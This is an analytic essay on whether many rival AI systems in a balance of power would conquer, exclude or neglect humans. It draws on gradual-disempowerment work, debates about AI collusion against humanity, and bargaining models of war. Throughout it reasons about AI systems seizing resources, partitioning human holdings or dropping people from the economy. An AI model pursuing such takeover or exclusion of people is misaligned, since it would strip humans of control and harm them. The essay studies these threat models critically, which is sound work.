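# Human exclusion without conflict in a stable balance among many AI systems

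## What a balance among many AI systems means for people outside it

Discussions of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to picture one of two futures. In one, a single AI system, usually called a singleton, ends up in control of the world. In the other, many AI systems of roughly similar strength compete and trade for a long time, and none can subdue the rest. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, calls this second future a "stable-ish equilibrium". It ranges from a handful of AI systems that deal with each other as great powers do to a vast population of them in something like a market.

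When rival AI systems restrain each other, this protects the systems but does not necessarily protect people, who may by then be far weaker than any of them. Many people nonetheless consider a future with many systems safer because of this restraint. The AI systems could conquer people, taking their resources or control by force or the threat of force. People could also lose their influence over what happens without being attacked, because others no longer need them, which is called exclusion without conflict.

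### Balance of power

In a balance of power, a concept from international relations, no single actor or likely alliance can defeat the rest without unacceptable losses. Such a balance is worth relying on only if it is also a stable equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing its behaviour alone and that the same pattern of behaviour returns after small disturbances.

An invented example with three states shows how this works. State A has 40 units of strength, and B and C have 30 each. Suppose, as a simplification, that the winner of a war loses as much strength as the defeated side had, then gains 35 units from the conquered territory. If A fought B alone, it would win and end with 40 − 30 + 35 = 45 units. But C would then face a stronger A with only 30 units, so C helps B from the start, and A does not attack because it would face 60 units with 40. A and B could defeat C and gain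 5 units in total, but B declines because it would be left with a stronger A and no ally. B and C could defeat A, but they would end with 55 units instead of 60, so they don't attack either. The same reasoning holds if A grows to 44, but the balance ends if A grows past 60, because B and C together could no longer stop it.

Suppose there is a fourth party, D, with 1 unit of strength and territory worth 10. If A, B and C seize D together, they lose 1 unit between them, gain 10 and are each 3 units better off. The calculations in the previous paragraph give the same results as before, so none of the three has put its own safety at risk. If D had 25 units of strength, D and A together would outweigh B and C, and both sides would want D as an ally. A balance protects parties that are strong enough to tip it. D might survive anyway because one of the three likes it or profits from trading with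 it, but the balance does not ensure that either is true.

### The optimists' claim

The idea that many AI systems would keep one another in order dates back to at least the 1980s, when the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that "AI systems can control AI systems". *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of a book on cooperation between people and machines from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, quotes him alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". The chapter proposes a framework of voluntary dealings in which agents "hold each other in check". The framework is modeled on the US Constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another because they did not expect to find angels to run them. An AI system that is a small player among many has an interest in maintaining the framework because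 the framework lets it use the others' abilities.

David Brin, a science-fiction author, has made the same case using the term reciprocal accountability, which means that rivals expose each other's errors and abuses. In Foresight Institute's *Mind children*, Brin writes that the most reassuring sight for ordinary humans would be "a great diversity of mega minds, contending with each other, politely". Brin (2026) adds in *Contemplating artificial intelligence* that powerful AI systems might choose such an arrangement for its creativity and wealth, but grants that it may be less stable than a hierarchy under one ruler.

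These writers agree on the slogan but give different reasons for it. Altman compares AI systems to a human population in which most members are good. If most AI systems care about people, they will protect people from the few that do not, but that protection comes from their goodwill, which somebody has to produce first. The Foresight Institute's chapter makes a stronger claim, arguing that in a voluntary world with many powers "we need not worry about their goal structure". Drexler (2025) argues more narrowly in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that AI systems find it harder to collude as they become more numerous and more diverse, and that people can therefore use untrusted systems to check each other. This scheme covers only AI that people employ, with people still choosing the plans, so it gives no assurance about independent AI powers.

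The Foresight Institute's version is the one that would help people who have no friends among the powerful, but it assumes that people are inside the framework. Animals were outside one, and the same chapter attributes the atrocities that humans commit against them to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Humans had courts, constitutions and rival states throughout, but these did little for animals, which could not vote, sue or join an alliance. The Foresight Institute answers that people, unlike animals, have the chance to set the boundaries in advance. That is a fair answer, but it makes people's safety depend on whether the stronger parties will keep to those boundaries later, when people can no longer enforce them.

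### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked for decades on the danger from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), considered a world with twenty superintelligences that have different goals, plus humanity. He argued that the natural equilibrium is one in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because people cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences and so cannot take part in the schemes that superintelligences use to coordinate. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the passage in a discussion with Robin Hanson of Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk* (2022).

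The argument depends on three premises: people cannot verify what AI systems promise, people add nothing to the deal, and AI systems can make deals among themselves. One can accept some of these premises and reject others, and the consequences depend on which ones.

Verification matters because a promise is worth little if the other side will later gain by breaking it. People rely on courts, reputations and some ability to read each other's faces. AI systems could have something better. Foresight Institute cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to read each other's source code might cooperate where one would normally expect them not to. A person cannot read a superintelligence's code and has no code of their own to show. They could hire an AI agent to do the reading, but would then have to trust the agent. So the premise looks sound for the case Yudkowsky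 describes. It establishes that people could not be parties to the deal, but they could still benefit from one if at least one of the parties wanted them to. Governments, for example, have agreed among themselves to stop hunting whales, although whales cannot sign treaties.

Whether people add anything depends on their leverage, meaning what they can withhold or destroy that others want. People now have a great deal of leverage because they run the power stations, chip factories and data centres, and an AI system that needed electricity would have to deal with them. This trade requires little trust, since each side can stop delivering if the other does. The premise that people add nothing is therefore a forecast about a time when machines can do all of this work. Foresight Institute disputes the forecast by citing the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which a party that is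 worse at everything can still specialise in what it is least bad at and find somebody to trade with. Some trade can remain worthwhile under this principle, but people could still receive too little for their part to live on.

The third premise, that AI systems can make deals among themselves, is the most disputed. Drexler's point about numbers and diversity counts against it. Hanson, an economist, also doubts it, accepting that AI systems may become powerful but seeing no reason for them to form "a coalition of them against us". Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, had compared people to horses, which lost out to humans because they coordinated badly. Hanson replied that horses never built humans, and that humans did not start out inside a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AI systems do start out serving particular people, and their first loyalties and habits might be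 tied to those people.

Kokotajlo answers that European powers fought one another constantly and still divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves, more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo writes that a prophet who had told a Native American people to register as a nation and rely on the European balance of power would have been "disastrously wrong". To address the point about integration, Kokotajlo imagines an island, Atlantis, which no army can invade because cliffs surround it. From 1500 on, the Atlanteans trade with Europeans and hire them in growing numbers, but their religion forbids them to learn European science. By 1800 the Europeans on the island outnumber them a hundred to one and run the whole economy, including its management and research. Kokotajlo finds it incredible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though the change was gradual and the first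 Europeans arrived in humble positions.

Colonial history shows that strong powers can be rivals and still jointly dispossess the weak, but we cannot infer from it how often AI systems would do the same. Kokotajlo cites conquests and revolutions as precedents, while Hanson cites steam engines and other machinery, and both are aware of the difference. Drexler's argument also offers only limited comfort here. Diversity is most useful against a secret plot, since one informer among twenty can ruin it, but the informer needs a reason to inform. People can provide that reason as long as they can reward or protect a defector. Once they cannot, twenty AI systems with little trust in each other may still find it easy to leave people out.

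Exclusion without conflict requires no pact. Each AI system can separately stop buying what people sell and stop asking what they think, just as customers can abandon a shop without coordinating. So if Hanson is right that a grand coalition of AI systems is improbable, people have good reason to worry less about joint conquest, but not yet about exclusion.

### A thousand systems that want other things

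Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since made a shorter argument that does not involve coalitions, in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that making a thousand AI systems does not help humanity if all of them care about slightly different strange things. Free and healthy people can last in such a world only if at least some of the systems specifically want them to. Even if a system professes this when it is young, keeping people around must remain the most efficient way for it or its descendants to get what they are really after.

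The page concedes that if developers knew how to make one AI system in ten good, people might obtain a tenth of the universe by building a great many systems and hoping that the good ones strike a deal on people's behalf. People would then gain from a bargain to which they were not a party, as in the case of the whales. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this possibility because they think developers are nowhere near hitting so narrow a target even ten percent of the time. The dispute is then about what the systems want rather than how many there are. A reader may well disagree with them about how narrow the target is, but they would still be right that adding more systems raises the chance that one of them cares about people only if the chance for each was above zero and their faults are not all the same. Kokotajlo notes that rival systems might be copies of one model, or products of similar training,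 and so have similar values. The chance that at least one of a thousand such systems cares about people would be closer to the chance for a single system than to the chance for a thousand independent ones.

### How near the present is to such a balance

In late 2026 the leading AI developers are closely matched. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

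The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, shows how quickly similar abilities reach everyone else. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it by taking the best open-weight model's score and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by then downloadable, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May.

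Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, which has more to do with power than what most benchmarks measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

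Is three months a small lead? That depends on how fast the leader improves. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or many will end up powerful, starts from the thought that a single winner is likely if the first system gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second appears. Beren makes the comparison more exact: the time in which a self-improving AI doubles its capability must be much shorter than the lag. If two developers improve at the same steady rate, with doubling time T, and one trails by a lag L, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). For a lag of 93 days:

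| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.4 times |
| 30 days | 8.6 times |
| 7 days | about 10,000 times |

Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the outcome is. Beren leans weakly towards the slow end, partly because training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, which allows very few rounds of improvement in a close race. The lag itself is also uncertain because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private.

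Close scores are also far from a balance of power among AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot own their models, decide what to train them for and pay for the machines they run on. Today's competition is between companies, and between the states that regulate them, with people in charge on every side. In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule the "country of geniuses in a data center" that some in the industry expect. Barak wants neither to have a monopoly on intelligence, and fears that power will by default concentrate in a few hands or in the AI.

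AI systems would become the balancing powers themselves only if they pursued aims that no owner effectively sets and commanded computing power, money and machinery without an owner's permission, while none of them pulled far ahead. For people to be left outside, as D was, the AI systems would also have to be able to manage without human work and consent. Owners could bring some of this about for ordinary commercial or military reasons, each handing over a little more control because a rival has done so. Most people, who own no AI company and direct no government, would be on the outside well before the owners were.

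## Conquest, exclusion and neglect told apart

People outside a balance of power would need different protections depending on how they stand to lose. Weapons may deter an invader, but they don't help against an employer who has stopped hiring, or a factory owner who pollutes a river without thinking about who drinks from it.

People can lose by conquest, which requires force or the threat of it, or by exclusion without conflict, which requires only that others stop needing them. They can also lose by neglect, when they are harmed because nobody takes them into account.

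*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control, a more precise term than influence, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in levels, so a person may freely decide what to eat but have no say in where power stations are built. People can also lose control over their lives without any person or AI system gaining control, as shoppers would if automated trading wrecked a food supply chain.

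### Four tests

Conquest differs from exclusion and neglect mainly in that someone uses or threatens force against people to get what they hold. The threat can be unspoken. A farmer who signs away land while armed drones circle the house has lost it to conquest, even if nobody fires. But if an engineer blasts a hillside and floods an unmapped village, the villagers' loss is due to neglect, because the engineer used force against the hillside and not to overcome them.

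A peaceful agreement between people and AI systems can still involve conquest or exclusion. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose people had 100 units of wealth before AI and would keep 60 if talks with the AI systems broke down. They would accept an offer of 65 and end up 35 units poorer than if AI had never existed. Whether this loss counts as conquest or exclusion depends on why people would lose 40 units if the talks failed. If the AI systems would attack, the agreement is a surrender and counts as conquest. If they would merely outbid people for land and energy, the loss is exclusion.

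The test of intention is whether anyone wants people to lose. Conquerors nearly always do, and in neglect nobody does. Exclusion can be intentional or unintentional. A company that replaces its staff with software usually just wants lower costs, while a lobbyist who campaigns to narrow the right to vote does want people to lose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by type, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. If that is right, people could lose control even if inspectors found no hostile plans in any AI system.

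The speed of a loss does not show whether it came from conquest, exclusion or neglect. An army can advance one province at a time, and a single statute can exclude millions of people overnight. Speed does affect how people respond. A sudden loss gives them something to resist, but when the loss is gradual, no single step may seem worth a fight, and each may leave them weaker for the next.

The last test is whether people could still reverse the loss. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count handing decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way of taking them back. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on people having such a way back. It answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is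 a good answer as long as these powers have effects. A legal right to switch off the system that runs the electricity grid is of little use if nobody can run the grid without it, so the test has to consider what people can do as well as what the law allows.

| | Conquest | Exclusion without conflict | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force or threat against people | Always | Never | Never |
| Somebody intends the loss | Nearly always | Sometimes | Never |
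| Pace | Sudden or stepwise | Usually stepwise | Sudden or stepwise |
| People can reverse it | If they keep enough strength | If they keep something others need, or a vote that counts | If they can make somebody take notice |
| What people lose | Resources or control | Influence | Health, livelihood or life |

Of the three, only conquest involves force. Exclusion and neglect differ in what people lose. One can lead to another. For example, people without influence are easy to neglect because nobody faces consequences for harming them.

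In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales classifies outcomes by what people lose, regardless of how they lose it. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away people's capacity to build good lives, and disenfranchisement takes away humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales points out that AI systems could incapacitate people without controlling them, by acquiring the resources that people live on. Even systems with modest aims could do this if there were enough of them, as locusts can strip a region although each one eats little. This would be neglect on a huge scale rather than conquest.

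### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of exclusion comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their thesis is that AI could end human influence for good by replacing people step by step, without a sudden jump in ability and without AI systems plotting together. It consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
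2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
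5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads between them, as when companies turn money into favourable laws.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The thesis that humans could be excluded without conflict depends largely on the idea that their usefulness has been protecting them without their noticing. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this protection is hard to see because no society has yet been without it. That also makes it hard to measure, and a reader who thinks votes and laws do most of the protecting will find the thesis much less alarming.

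Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off or grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from the worse outcome of absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs, however rich the economy around them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people control 90, and grows to produce 2,000, of which people control 200. Their income has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 10. If food, housing and energy for everyone now cost 150 units, people live comfortably and have lost only relative influence. If AI buyers have bid up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost 250 units, people can no longer afford them despite their higher income.

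The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and knowledge now spread more widely than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In government, relative disempowerment might mean that elections continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

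The early stages the thesis describes closely fit the definition of exclusion without conflict: nobody uses force, nobody needs to intend the loss, and it happens in steps and becomes effectively irreversible. The final stage fits less well, because Kulveit and colleagues describe AI-equipped security forces that could shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government. A government that takes away people's liberties and breaks up their protests is using force against them, which is conquest by the first test, even if everything leading up to it was peaceful.

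In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) raises a related objection, that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, strike, vote and panic, often because of what they expect rather than what has happened, and this may slow the spread of AI, reverse it or start an open conflict. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and reply that pressure in each system spreads to the others. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why it would not lead to conflict. Exclusion can remain free of conflict only if people do not resist much, or if they resist early enough to win.

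### Adding independent AI powers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies and states drive human disempowerment by adopting AI because their competitors do. The paper does not assume a balance among independent AI systems, and every AI system in its scenario could be doing what its owner asked. It mentions that some AI systems might come to own themselves, but its argument does not depend on this.

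Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, all of which need a government that can impose them. A government can tax a company, but it is much less clear that it could tax one of several AI systems that each rival a great power. Adding such systems to a scenario with no obvious conqueror also makes conquest possible, because they would have aims of their own and could decide to take what people hold.

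Competition would also affect how generous the AI systems are. In Mohseni's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so one that leaves people a share grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least as large as that share. If generous systems leave people 10 percent of their resources, and inspectors catch a selfish system half the time, the inspectors must take more than 20 percent of its resources each time to keep selfish systems from spreading. In a balance of power, the AI systems might inspect one another, but only if they had some reason to punish each other for how they treat people.

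Bales notes that in a world with several competing AI systems, people might ally with some against others. This would help people as long as they had something to offer an ally. They have no comparable opportunity with a company or state that merely follows its competitors.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Brennan-Marquez's *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, draws on biology for a more hopeful view. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) It argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relations that are not catastrophic. In mutualism both sides gain, as people and bees do. In conflict avoidance each side keeps away because it loses less that way, as with swimmers and jellyfish. In indifference the stronger side ignores the weaker,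 as people ignore most plankton.

Mutualism is the most attractive of these, and people have an advantage over ants because they can talk to AI systems and agree on terms. But mutualism tends to end when the need ends. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors depended on mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells. Once it had acquired another way to do an essential job that mitochondria had done, it lost them altogether.

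Mohseni's model makes the condition exact for an AI that does not care about people at all. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them. Cooperation is then worth a fraction 1 − θ to the AI, and that is the largest share of resources it would give up to get it. Let *x* be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can keep them there only if

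1 − θ > *x*.

Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that would lose 30 percent of its output without people would still gain by giving them that tenth, although it may bargain them down to less. If the loss falls to 5 percent, the AI will give them at most 5 percent of the resources, which leaves them worse off than before AI existed. Better technology helps people by reducing the share of resources they need, so the outcome depends on whether that share falls faster than their usefulness to the AI.

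When neither side gains from the other, they may separate. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model of an economy with many AI agents, in which the much more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker AI agents in any equilibrium. Two economies could then run side by side. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that on a finite planet they may conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get what it wanted without touching anything they have.

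Brennan-Marquez argues that catastrophic outcomes are a small share of all relations between species and between human groups, and that we should expect AI to follow the pattern. On this view, greater ability is no reason to expect more catastrophe, because it makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as eradication. But Brennan-Marquez also concedes that people were indifferent to many of the species they have wiped out or may soon wipe out.

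This concession weakens the essay's argument more than the essay acknowledges. In a hypothetical world of 1,000 species, 990 live where people have no wish to build and 10 live in a forest that people clear. Nine of the 10 die out. People's relations with more than 99 percent of the species were harmless, yet a species in that forest had a 90 percent chance of extinction. How people would fare among AI systems depends on which group they resemble, and people live on accessible land, close to fresh water, power lines and mines, where an AI industry might well want to build.

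The argument about ability has a similar gap. It is sound as a comparison of deliberate eradication with deliberate avoidance, but it leaves out side effects, which grow with the scale of what somebody does. People left the deep sea alone for most of history because they could not reach it. Brennan-Marquez therefore gives a fair reason to doubt that AI systems would set out to conquer people, but very little reassurance about neglect.

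### Hard cases

Horses are the standard comparison for workers whom machines replace. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920. The number fell by 44 percent over the next two decades and was below 3.4 million by 1958, about 87 percent less than in 1920. Owners bought tractors and cars, bred fewer foals and sold animals they no longer worked, some of them to slaughterhouses. The slaughter was force, but it was a result of the horses' loss of usefulness and not the cause, so the case belongs with exclusion rather than conquest. However, horses never had influence in the sense of setting goals, only the protection that comes from being useful.

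Horse numbers later recovered in part. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put the population at ten million, and EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry* cites an American Horse Council figure of about 7.2 million for 2017. These counts may not cover the same animals as the older ones, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Numbers recovered because people enjoy riding and keeping horses, which was lucky for the horses. They did nothing to bring the recovery about, so by the test of reversibility they had still lost for good.

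Orangutans lose their forest to companies that want timber or land for oil palms. They were never part of the economy, so they had no influence to lose. Bulldozing their home is neglect rather than conquest, because the company uses its machines against trees and would clear the land the same way if no orangutan lived there. If a guard shoots an orangutan to keep it off land where it used to live, that is conquest. The difference may mean little to the orangutan, but it matters for prevention, because a company that gives no thought to orangutans may change its route at small cost once somebody makes it care, while a company that wants them gone will not.

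Suppose people can no longer afford food because AI companies have lawfully bought the farmland. Each seller agreed to the price, and many of those who go hungry never owned land. This is exclusion in its absolute form, and also neglect if the buyers gave no thought to the effect on food. It is not conquest, even though police would stop the hungry from taking the harvest, because the police would take nothing that the hungry had held. The buyer's intention can make such a case conquest. A buyer who corners the grain supply to make people hand over their homes is conducting a siege, which is conquest even when every purchase is legal.

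A change of law can also take everything from people without bloodshed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers a sufficiently capable AI that disregards human property rights, captures all physical capital and sets people's incomes as it likes, possibly at zero. Suppose it does this by statute, and everybody complies. This is conquest, because people comply knowing that machines would evict them if they refused. Taxes and land reform also rest on a threat of force, but citizens who can vote out the government have some control over them. The statute is different if the people who lose by it had no power to stop it. They may have lost that power peacefully, over decades, in which case their earlier exclusion made the conquest easy.

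The last case is a population of rich pensioners who own shares and live well but have no vote or other say in decisions. If they lost the vote without force, because the state no longer needed their work, taxes or consent, this is exclusion without conflict and relative disempowerment. It isn't neglect, because they have come to no harm. If soldiers closed the polling stations, it is conquest, even if the pensioners still live well.

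The pensioners' position resembles a future Robin Hanson has recommended, in which people live on retirement income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI system, the pensions depend on how that system regards people. The alternative is to build a constraint into the AI systems that pay the pensions, and somebody would have to do that while people could still insist on it.

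### Comfort without influence

Kulveit and colleagues think it would be a catastrophe if all of humanity ended up in the pensioners' position. They argue that even if nobody's quality of life fell, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends it chose, and with it an enormous part of its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise group permanent disempowerment with extinction and irreversible collapse, and say explicitly that people could survive and prosper materially under it.

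Another argument for the same answer concerns security. Bales discusses the view, which goes back to the philosopher Philip Pettit, that a party with unchecked power over others dominates them even if it never uses that power. On this view, pensioners with a kind master are still dominated, and the kindness may not last.

Brennan-Marquez points out that it would be odd to call domestication a catastrophe for pet cats, which no longer have to spend energy finding food. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. People would have no say in most of what civilisation did, yet some would deny that this was disempowerment. Bales adds that the arrangement might even be just if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, though this would not show that people should create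 such systems. Most people alive today also have almost no influence over the course of civilisation, and few regard their lives as a disaster for that reason.

That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people without influence today still live under governments and companies that other people run and that depend on human work. If neither were true, the pensioners' comfort would last only as long as the motives of whoever provides it. Anyone who denies that the pensioners have suffered a catastrophe must therefore explain why those motives should be expected to last.

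If people's comfort were secure, the case for calling the outcome a catastrophe would rest only on lost potential and would be harder to prove. Much would depend on what the AI systems did with everything people no longer controlled, and on how much people value being able to correct a mistake as well as comfort. Mohseni accepts that an AI with limited goals would need few resources to satisfy people who care only about consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the AI need it to care enough to let them.

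## Whether AI systems in balance would find conquest worth its cost

An AI system strong enough to conquer people might still decide against it, because even the winner loses something in a war. Political scientists often reason about such decisions with the bargaining model of war, whose best-known version comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon starts from the fact that fighting destroys things, so two sides that end a war with a certain division of land or money would both have been richer if they had agreed on that division beforehand. Even if the attacker expected to gain more than it lost, an explanation of the war also has to show why the two sides didn't settle on a deal that both liked better.

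Fearon illustrates this with two parties who have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each party $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all $100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each party, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

### What people could keep in a deal

To apply the model to AI, let the stake be everything that people and AI systems hold between them, and set its value to 1. The AI side may be one system or several acting together. In a war, it wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. The war costs the AI side *a* and costs people *h*, measured as fractions of the stake.

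The AI side expects *p* − *a* from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. People expect 1 − *p* − *h*, so they prefer any deal in which the AI side's share is below *p* + *h*. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI side's share lies between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *h*,

with the upper end capped at 1, because nobody can hold more than everything. This is the bargaining range, and it always exists as long as war costs both sides something.

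People do best when the AI side gets the least it would accept. They then keep 1 − *p* + *a*, their chance of winning plus what the AI side saves by not fighting. The losses people would suffer in a war make them willing to accept less but do not raise this maximum.

| Invented case | *p* | *a* | Least the AI side accepts | Most people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI side is much stronger and war is cheap for it | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
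| War also exposes the AI side to rival AI systems | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| The AI systems act together and are almost sure to win | nearly 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A balance of power among AI systems helps people in the second case. An AI system that fights people uses up machines and computing power, and its rivals may take advantage. It therefore has more to lose, and people can keep almost twice as much. If the rivals join the attack, that danger disappears, and the most that people can keep falls to a thousandth.

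Even these figures assume that people bargain well. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a side able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If the AI side makes the offer, people get only 1 − *p* − *h*, or nothing if that is below zero. In the first case, they get nothing if a war would cost them 5 percent of the stake or more, and a war against much stronger machines could easily cost them more than that.

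The model therefore gives a reason to expect peace, but the losses a war would cause can deter fighting without leading to a good settlement. It would still be conquest if people handed over 85 percent of everything because the AI side would otherwise attack.

How bad a small share would be depends on what the parties are dividing. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AI systems, describes an AI that is 99.9 percent sure it could take over but offers people 0.1 percent of the reachable universe to avoid the remaining risk. The proposal calls this deal far better for people than fighting, but also proof that they have already failed catastrophically at making AI share their goals. That share of the universe would still be enormous, while the same share of the Earth's land would be roughly the area of Bangladesh.

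Whether AI systems would gain from conquest also depends on what they already own. In Powell's version of the model, a party threatens war only if fighting is worth more to it than the status quo. Suppose AI systems had come to own 94 percent of everything through lawful trade and investment. An attack worth 92 percent to them would leave them worse off, so they would leave people alone. If they owned 10 percent, they would gain a great deal from the same attack. AI systems therefore have less reason to conquer people who have peacefully lost their share of the economy, though this is little comfort to anyone who wanted to keep that share.

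### What rivals add to the cost of war

The increase from 0.08 to 0.15 depends on rivals being willing to punish an attack on people, or at least to use it to gain an advantage over the attacker. They have a motive to do so if the attacker would come out stronger. But a share of the spoils may satisfy them instead, as with the weak fourth state in the earlier example.

Fearon describes the European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others make matching gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in roughly this way between 1772 and 1795. Compensation kept the peace among strong states at the expense of a weaker one. If AI systems in balance could agree on such divisions, their rivalry would make conquest harder for a lone attacker but do little to prevent a partition.

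The AI systems may find it hard to agree on who gets which power stations, mines and data centres, because a mistake could leave one of them dangerously strong. They would also have to trust each other during the attack. The figure of 0.001 applies to a coalition that has solved these problems. Otherwise *a* could stay well above 0.001, particularly if members suspected that one of them was holding back forces to use afterwards.

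The cost of war also matters more when there is less to win. Fearon's *a* measures the cost relative to the value of the stake, so it can be large even if a war would do little damage. Suppose the AI systems are certain to win, their own holdings are safe, and the only stake is what people still own. If a war would cost the AI systems 5 units, they would lose by attacking people who own 4, but they can demand up to 95 from people who own 100. People can keep about as much as a war would cost the AI systems, however much they start with. They can therefore keep more by making themselves harder to conquer, but not simply by owning more.

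Rivalry might also protect people if they can move. Thompson (2025) models AI systems that would like to seize whatever they can, and finds that they hold back under surprisingly weak conditions. If people can flee to a rival, an AI system that takes too much loses them. Even a single AI system from which nobody can flee has what economists call an encompassing interest in what people produce, much as a dictator who expects to collect taxes for decades has a reason not to ruin the taxpayers. An AI system with no long-term interest in people may still keep its bargains, because people can withhold what they have yet to produce.

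All of these incentives depend on people producing something that AI systems want. Suppose a person produces 10 units a year for the AI system that hosts them and needs 3 units of support. Rival hosts will compete for that person by taking less, and could let them keep up to 7 units beyond their upkeep. If the person produces only 2 units, no host gains by taking them in, so the freedom to leave is worth nothing. Thompson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect restraint while human work is still valuable, but not in the later period, when conquest would also be easiest.

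### When the two sides disagree about who would win

A bargaining range does little good if the parties can't find it. The most familiar reason they can't is that they disagree about who would win. If both parties in Fearon's $100 example feel certain of victory, each expects $100 − $20 = $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much.

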